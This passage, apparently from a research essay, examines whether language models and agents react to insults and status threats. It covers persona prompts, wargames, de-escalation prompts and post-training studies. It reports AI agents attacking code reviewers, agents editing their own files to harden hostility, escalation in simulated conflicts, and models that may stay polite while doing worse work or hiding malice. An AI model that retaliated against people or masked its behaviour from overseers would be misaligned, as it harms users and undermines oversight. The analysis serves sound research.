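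Alex's score for dominance is more revealing, because his description says nothing about wanting power. Fu measured dominance when the boys shared out a prize of candy, a scene with no provocation. Alex scored almost as high as Bailey, whose description emphasizes power and status, and was far more selfish than David. DeepSeek-V3 apparently gave Alex other traits of an aggressive boy, perhaps from what it had read about such boys. Marks and colleagues describe something similar in training, where a model that learns one habit of a character picks up others. A prompt that makes an agent proud of its code might likewise make it vindictive, even if the prompt doesn't mention vindictiveness.

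Bailey wants admiration and position among his classmates, yet he hardly retaliates, because he sees no advantage in it. The prompt deliberately made him seek status without being touchy, but people can be like this too. A test that measured only retaliation would miss his interest in status.

Fu also used interviews and focus groups in which researchers presented the same eight scenes to real participants. The simulation separated the types of aggression in all eight scenes, but the human interviews did so adequately in only five. Fu suspects that explicit descriptions exaggerate boundaries that are blurred in real people, though the participants may also have given the answers they thought adults wanted. I expect exaggeration explains at least part of the difference, because the model's prompt constantly describes a boy as hot-tempered, even though a real hot-tempered boy is sometimes tired,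 amused or afraid of the teacher.

The experiment can't show how DeepSeek-V3 reacts by default, because every boy was assigned a personality. David is the comparison group, but his prompt told him to assume that any harm was an accident. Fu also didn't run the same scenes without the provocation, so we can't calculate D, the difference a slight makes, for any of the four boys.

### Personality by degrees

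If a description in the prompt could reliably raise or lower a trait in a model, researchers could at least use models to study how people with that trait respond to unfair treatment. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues tested whether descriptions can do this in *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), using the ultimatum game. Seven models played responders who could accept or refuse a share of $10. The prompt set either agreeableness or openness to experience at one of nine levels, using adjectives with qualifiers from "extremely" down to "a bit". The researchers ran each combination of offer and level 50 times.

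In an earlier study of people, participants who were more agreeable or more open accepted unfair offers more often. The models also generally accepted more offers when the prompt made them more agreeable, but all seven rejected more when it made them more open. In every model except GPT-4, raising a trait by one level sometimes moved choices in the opposite direction from the trait's overall effect.

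The human results are correlations among ordinary people, few of whom have extreme traits. That might explain strange behaviour at the ends of the scale, but it doesn't easily explain a general trend in the wrong direction. The model may associate open-mindedness with a different response to a bad offer, such as questioning it.

Zakazov and colleagues saw something similar in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In the original, an experimenter ordered participants to give a "learner" what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. Later research on people linked agreeableness to giving stronger shocks, perhaps because agreeable people find it hard to defy someone in charge. The models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o characters prompted to be as agreeable as possible always quit before 315 volts, the point where the learner starts pounding on the wall, while the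 least agreeable characters rarely quit.

The researchers think the prompt signalled how good or evil the character was. If they are right, an experiment that tells a model to be proud may produce a proud man from a story, who answers every insult, and we may learn little from it about how proud people actually behave. Similarly, when designers write a prompt to make an agent agreeable towards its superiors, they could make it more willing to disobey them.

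The runs without an assigned personality come closer to showing each model's default behavior. GPT-3.5 rejected most offers more often than people do, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected them less often. The other four models were nearer to the human rates, but they switched more abruptly from refusing to accepting as the offer rose. Models therefore differ even without an assigned character, and the same character could start from a different rejection rate in each. However, the responders were reacting to low offers and had not been insulted.

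### Russia without a grievance

A wargame with NATO officers shows what can happen when a prompt names a proud country but doesn't mention its pride. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, held in November 2025, in which fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the scenario, Russia has anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near the Arctic islands of Svalbard, and the alliance has about a day, in five turns, to respond.

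When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film footage to make Norway look like the aggressor. These moves were hostile, but the model stopped short of open conflict throughout the game. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything that looked disproportionate or emotional.

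Experts on Russia found this too reasonable. They told Wolfe that Russian leaders see power in terms of status and visible strength, and that avoiding humiliation often matters more to them than material losses. The prompt gave Putin's government the most weight in decisions but didn't mention any of this or describe Putin's temperament.

The training text must include a great deal about Russian resentment of the West, but the name "Russia" apparently wasn't enough to bring it out. This is only mild evidence against a strong default, because the prompt also penalised escalation to reflect the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe thinks this penalty and such models' general tendency to give reasonable, consensus-style answers both contributed to the calm. A single game with an older model can't separate the two effects. Payne's leaders, whose profiles did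 mention prestige and the fear of looking weak, behaved far more violently, but they also played by different rules.

Wolfe suggests that future versions could greatly increase Russia's tolerance for risk after "a perceived humiliation". That might produce a better opponent for training officers, but it would be useless as evidence about the model because the designers themselves would have scripted the reaction.

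### Asking for restraint

Prompts can also reduce escalation. In their small rerun of Rivera and colleagues' wargame, Elbaum and Panter tried three additions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. The mildest, under 50 words long, summarized research on how conflicts escalate. Among other things, it warned that adversaries may feel threatened by offensive weapons and misread a country's actions. It lowered the average escalation score by only 8%.

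The other two made the model write down its thoughts before acting. In one, the model wrote about its strategy to "balance objectives while reducing the chances of unintended and undesired adversary responses", which lowered the score by 28%. In the other, it wrote about "the de-escalation strategies to reduce risk", which lowered the score by 57%. Both allowed up to 250 words and included an assurance that nobody else would see them, so most of the difference in effect probably comes from naming de-escalation as the subject.

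The 57% reduction was large in practice. Violent escalation fell by more than 80%, and nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation to zero. Tension still grew over the two weeks, but the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 under the original prompt.

It is unknown whether this holds in other scenarios. Elbaum and Panter used only the version with no initial crisis, and a country that has just been attacked might be harder to restrain. They ran each prompt ten times, only on Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and should therefore be hard to restrain. They also did not measure how well the nations achieved their objectives, so the gentler prompt could have made them worse at defending themselves.

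The experiment doesn't show whether a de-escalation prompt makes an agent less sensitive to insults, because it included no slights. A prompt can lower escalation in general without changing how much an insult adds. Suppose an agent escalates in 40% of runs after a polite message and 60% after an insulting one, and the de-escalation prompt lowers these rates to 10% and 30%. The agent is much safer, but D, the difference between the two rates, is still 20 percentage points. If the rate after an insulting message also fell to 10%, the prompt would have removed the sensitivity too.

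The same calculation works for characters:

effect of a character on status sensitivity = D with the character − D with a plain prompt

If a plain coding agent attacks reviewers in 1% of cases after a belittling rejection and never after a technical one, D is 1 point. If the "programming God" file raises those rates to 9% and 6%, D is 3 points. The file would then make attacks much more common after both kinds of rejection, but add only 2 points to the agent's sensitivity to slights.

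### Portrayal, default and real agents

A model told to be proud is portraying pride, and its default reaction shows only when the prompt doesn't specify one. By that standard, the boys in Fu's study are portrayals. So are Campedelli and colleagues' abusive guards, at least in the conversations where the prompt made them abusive. MJ Rathbun is somewhere in between, because its file specified self-regard and stubbornness but didn't include the insults, which came from either the agent or its operator.

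Portrayal doesn't always follow from a description. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices.

OpenClaw's default file isn't neutral. It includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) lists "have opinions" and "earn trust through competence" among the file's other principles. Even an operator who adds nothing therefore gets an agent with a written self-image that ties its standing to the quality of its work, and a reviewer who dismisses the work can challenge that self-image. To find a model's default reaction, researchers would have to try several plain prompts and see whether the reaction appears with all of them.

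For the people an agent deals with, its assigned character may matter more than the model's default behavior. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), security researchers estimated that about 17,000 people owned the agents on Moltbook, and each owner can write whatever character they like. Shambaugh grants that such agents may only be playing characters but considers this irrelevant, just as it makes no difference to a householder whether a burglar is a professional or just trying it out. He is right that the harm is the same, but the distinction still matters for prevention. If the reaction comes from the file describing the character, a better file should stop it. If it comes from the model, a polite file might only hide it until the agent encounters a situation the file doesn't cover.

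The effect of a prompt is harder to separate from an agent's own reaction when the agent can edit its own files. An agent could begin with a plain description, read a contemptuous review, and add a line telling itself never to stand down. Its later hostility would then look like obedience to a prompt. An experiment could test for this by giving agents a plain file that they are free to edit, sending half of them a belittling rejection and the other half a technical one, and comparing the files a week later.

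## How much does post-training change the reaction?

Post-training shapes a model before anyone prompts it, and could weaken or hide a reaction the model learned from text. If developers reward calm replies to angry users, the reaction could weaken until an insult no longer affects what the model does. If the rewards cover only the wording, the model could stay polite but do worse work for a rude user. Post-training could also create a reaction the base model never had, for example by rewarding an agent for beating its rivals.

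Telling these apart requires a base model and a post-trained version of the same model, both facing the same slight. It also requires separate measurements of words and choices. For each of them:

effect of post-training = D after post-training − D in the base model

The table shows invented values of D, in percentage points, for writing a hostile reply and for rejecting a good offer.

| What post-training did | Hostile reply, base | Hostile reply, post-trained | Rejected offer, base | Rejected offer, post-trained |
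|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened the reaction | 30 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Hid the reaction | 30 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Created a reaction | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

All three post-trained models write the same polite messages, so a researcher who read only the messages would think them equally calm.

Researchers can also check whether a model is hiding something by reading its activations. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, to rate the motives of a doctor who had learned of a colleague's fraudulent billing. Just before each rating, they read the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on texts that state a motive outright. They put the activations and ratings on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts stating the motive and 0 the level for texts stating its opposite. When the doctor reported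 the fraud to the authorities, a wish to harm or humiliate others scored 0.16 in the activations and 0.01 in the ratings, a gap that could be chance. Duty scored 0.66 in the activations and 1.26 in the ratings. The model seems to have exaggerated the doctor's virtue, but it hid little malice.

The same method could test reactions to insults, but here the model was judging someone else's motives and had not been insulted itself. Wu and Shi also ran the base version, but its ratings barely differed between motives, so they couldn't tell whether post-training had removed the malice.

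### Rejecting Gemma's answers

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested how nine models from seven families respond when a user keeps rejecting their work. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were ordinary requests or simple questions, such as the capital of France, where the user rejected even a correct answer. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." In one set of conversations they were aggressive ("This is pathetic"), disappointed or sarcastic. Another model scored the most negative emotion in each response from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as strong distress.

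In eight-turn puzzle conversations, Gemma 3 27B showed strong distress over 70% of the time. Google's Gemini models also became distressed, but without Gemma's worst breakdowns into gibberish. Every model from the other five families (Qwen, OLMo, Claude, GPT and Grok) showed strong distress less than 1% of the time.

Gemma's distress in these eight-turn conversations depended on the user's rejections, even though the user was never rude. When the researchers replaced each rejection with "Okay" or "Continue", its average score stayed at about 1.7 instead of climbing to 5.5. Much of the escalation apparently also came from Gemma continuing the tone of its own earlier replies. When the researchers hid those replies from it, about 14% of responses showed strong distress by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the replies were visible.

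A second test used much clearer slights. Claude Sonnet had up to 20 turns to make a model angry, afraid, depressed or frustrated, without asking it to play a role. To provoke anger, Sonnet could use condescension, personal attacks or dismissive remarks such as "calm down". To provoke depression, Sonnet could call the model worthless or use a rank cue by comparing it with superior alternatives. Gemma scored higher than the other models for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. The researchers averaged each score over about 50 conversations with all kinds of provocation, so the results don't show the effect of condescension alone.

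Gemma's distress was mostly directed at itself. In one reply it wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." This looks more like submission than retaliation, and an agent that behaved this way in a negotiation would probably give in. Gemini 2.5 Flash once came closer to defending its dignity when it told the user, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages," although that is also a sensible way to end a pointless exchange.

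### Base and post-trained versions

Base models don't reliably hold a conversation, so Soligo and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a reply and let it continue. They took 20 distressed replies by Gemma and cut each one off where emotion first appeared. For the puzzles, they also cut the replies near the start, while the tone was still neutral. Another model then reworded the openings so that their style wouldn't favour Gemma.

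The base versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo behaved similarly, with strong distress in between 5% and 14% of their continuations of the ordinary requests and questions. Post-training made the families less alike. From a neutral opening, strong distress appeared in 2% of base Gemma's continuations and 6% of post-trained Gemma's, compared with 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

Post-training moved three similar base models in opposite directions, which suggests that training text alone doesn't determine the reaction. The text may still matter, because all three models produced some expressions of distress before post-training. Google's post-training may have strengthened an existing tendency in Gemma, but its details aren't public. The comparison used only 20 openings, all from conversations in which Gemma had expressed severe distress.

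A much larger comparison suggests that post-training usually makes models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what 208,021 participants did in hundreds of psychology experiments. Base models nearly always predicted better than post-trained versions of the same model. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't examine reactions to slights separately. If those reactions follow the general pattern, newer assistants should react to slights less like people than their base models do.

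If the base and post-trained versions of a model reacted similarly, that would be evidence that post-training had left the reaction in place. Tagliabue and colleagues found their pain direction in both kinds of model, so post-training doesn't seem to remove the representation of being hurt. Its effect on behaviour is harder to establish, because few studies compare base and post-trained versions of the same model. Rivera and colleagues included GPT-4-Base in their wargame, but its near-random choices make it a poor baseline. No one seems to have published a comparison of how both versions of one model act after an insult when the payoffs are the same.

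### Training Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues first tried reassurance. They told Gemma in the prompt that it was naturally calm and didn't take criticism personally, and they added encouragement to each rejection. In three-turn conversations the average score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still showed strong distress.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, to train Gemma on 650 calm responses. This didn't reduce the distress, and training on a version written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased it. The researchers suspect that this training made Gemma's answers longer, which left more room for emotion.

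Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely, worked much better. The researchers made one pass through 280 pairs, each with a calm and a distressed response to the same puzzle. Across all the tests, strong distress fell from 35% of responses to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to ordinary questions and rude users, and scores on mathematics and science tests didn't fall. However, when the model continued a reply that was already close to a breakdown, 38% of its continuations showed strong distress, about the same as for the base model.

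This training defined calm narrowly. One of the preferred answers scored 0 for negative emotion even though it included "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase" and several apologies. After training, the model answered one rejection with "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" The training removed despair but may well have left the deference in place, so Gemma could still concede as much after a slight as it did before.

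Soligo and colleagues also checked whether the training had changed only Gemma's wording. A model processes text through a stack of layers, the last of which are closest to the choice of words. Training only the layers from the 40th onwards had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. If only the wording had changed, training the last layers should have been enough.

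Next, they measured how strongly the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words, compared with ordinary conversations. In one long conversation, the original Gemma's anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of its first reply, and sadness later became stronger than anger. When the retrained model processed the same text, neither score went above 0.2. Over 12 conversations, the peak for negative emotions was about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one. In the original model, scores for negative emotions were already elevated before any emotion appeared in its text.

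This is fairly good evidence that the training weakened the distress instead of hiding it. But the measure tracks the emotion words a model is inclined to write, which is close to what the training targeted. A tendency to do worse work for a rude user might not involve such words, and Soligo and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma's choices changed. The early rise in anger is interesting because the model's text is mostly apologetic, but the anger words may include words for frustration, so the anger may not have been directed at the user.

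### Neurons that respond to aggressive text

In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons, the small units of a network, that respond to aggression. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 (instruction tuning is a form of post-training). They counted how often each neuron was active on aggressive and on harmless text, and kept those active almost only on the aggressive text. They did this in seven languages and selected the neurons found in all seven.

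The overlap found in the paper is therefore between languages within one model. The paper defines this overlap as the number of neurons on every list divided by the number on at least one list, but reports no values. It also doesn't compare a base model's neurons with those of its instruction-tuned version, which is the overlap that matters for inheritance. If each version had 1,000 such neurons and they shared 600, the overlap would be 600/1,400, or 43%. A high figure would suggest that post-training had preserved much of the mechanism, though the same neurons could still affect the model's behavior differently.

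Basu and colleagues then damped the neurons while the models wrote, and steered the activations towards those for harmless text. In English, the share of unsafe answers fell by 56 percentage points in base Mistral and 40 in instruction-tuned Mistral. In Llama, it fell by 51 points in the base version but only 1 in the tuned version, probably because tuned Llama already refused most of the requests. The result for tuned Mistral suggests that post-training did not remove everything that contributes to harmful answers. But because the method combined damping with steering, damping the neurons may explain only part of the drop.

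"Aggression" is a misleading name for what these neurons detect, and an agent could have many of them and still not mind being mocked. The aggressive text came from TechHazardQA, a set of harmful technical questions, and contained no insults aimed at the model. The method also worsened summaries of news articles. Basu and colleagues attribute this to stories about violence and crime activating the same neurons.

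### Training to reason and to win

Post-training can also change how agents treat each other when nobody insults anyone. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of models at three stages: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several games, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. In the six games where models could choose whether to cooperate, seeing the longer history lowered cooperation by 1 percentage point in base models, 8 after the first stage of post-training and 11 after the second. Most of the change therefore came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards.

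Post-trained models may cooperate less because they take longer to resume cooperating after another model defects. Or the base models may have been barely responding to the game's incentives. In a game where players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, base models gave 53% or 54% of the time, however large the benefit, which is close to chance. The post-trained versions gave at most 16% of the time, so some of the apparent loss of cooperation may only be a change from near-random choices to deliberate ones.

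*Coopshift* also separates retaliation from planning for later rounds by telling post-trained models that they were in the final round of a game in which players contribute to a shared pool. Keeping the money always earned more, and nobody could respond afterwards. Showing the record of earlier rounds still lowered contributions by 16 percentage points after the first stage of post-training and 12 after the second, though results varied widely between model families. The models may have been reacting to how others had behaved, or they may have been copying the pattern in the record.

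Reasoning seems to make models less likely to cooperate, but no more likely to punish others for not cooperating. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones. The table shows how often, in 100 trials each, they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma and how often they paid to punish a player who had not cooperated with them.

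| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Cooperated without | Cooperated with | Punished without | Punished with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 0% | 90% | 79% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cooperated less and punished less in these games with its reasoning mode on. Results differed between model families in games that involved punishing on behalf of a third party or rejecting a low offer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models contributed less to a shared pool and were less willing to join groups that sanction free-riders. An agent angered by unfair treatment should punish more, so these models seem more selfish than easily offended.

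However, training may not be the cause. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through the decision in 15 steps, its cooperation in a one-off game fell from 96% to 33%, with no change to the model.

The closest these games come to a slight is an opponent who smiles after exploiting the model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents and showed them a picture of the opponent's face after each round. Some opponents looked happy after exploiting the model and regretful after both had cooperated, while others looked happy after both had cooperated and regretful after exploiting it. In an analysis that combined three older models with human players, cooperation averaged 44% against opponents who looked happy after exploiting and 55% against those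 who looked regretful. Newer reasoning models relied more on the opponent's moves and reputation, and the faces affected them only in some conditions.

A gloating face doesn't lower the player's payoff, so this experiment comes close to the controlled test. But the face also indicates what the opponent wants, which is useful when there are more rounds to play. The newer models may use that information only when the opponent's moves leave some doubt. As de Melo and colleagues point out, the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training data and safety training, so we can't attribute all of the change to reasoning.

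Reinforcement learning in competitive games can create retaliation more directly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models in three games, including a prisoner's dilemma with its name and usual labels removed. When they rewarded each agent only for its own points, the agents became greedy in every game. Greed alone isn't retaliation, because an agent that always defects isn't responding to what the other player does.

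The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the training. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, the term is:

extra weight on an action = β × (agent's recent results − expected results) × (action's benefit to the opponent − expected benefit)

Here β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose β is 1, the agent has recently done 3 points worse than expected, and an action leaves the opponent 2 points worse off than expected. The extra weight is (−3) × (−2) = 6, so training encourages the action. If the agent had done 3 points better than expected, the weight would be −6, and training would discourage the action. Agents trained this way cooperated with cooperative opponents and punished greedy ones.

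These agents learned to retaliate because it increased their payoffs, without being trained on stories of revenge. Piche and colleagues consider this an improvement, since greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary post-trained model that was too cooperative. Nobody tested how the retrained agents respond to insults. They would presumably ignore an insult that didn't lower their payoffs, because the formula includes only payoffs. But if rude messages often came just before exploitation during training, the agents might learn to treat rudeness as a warning and strike first.
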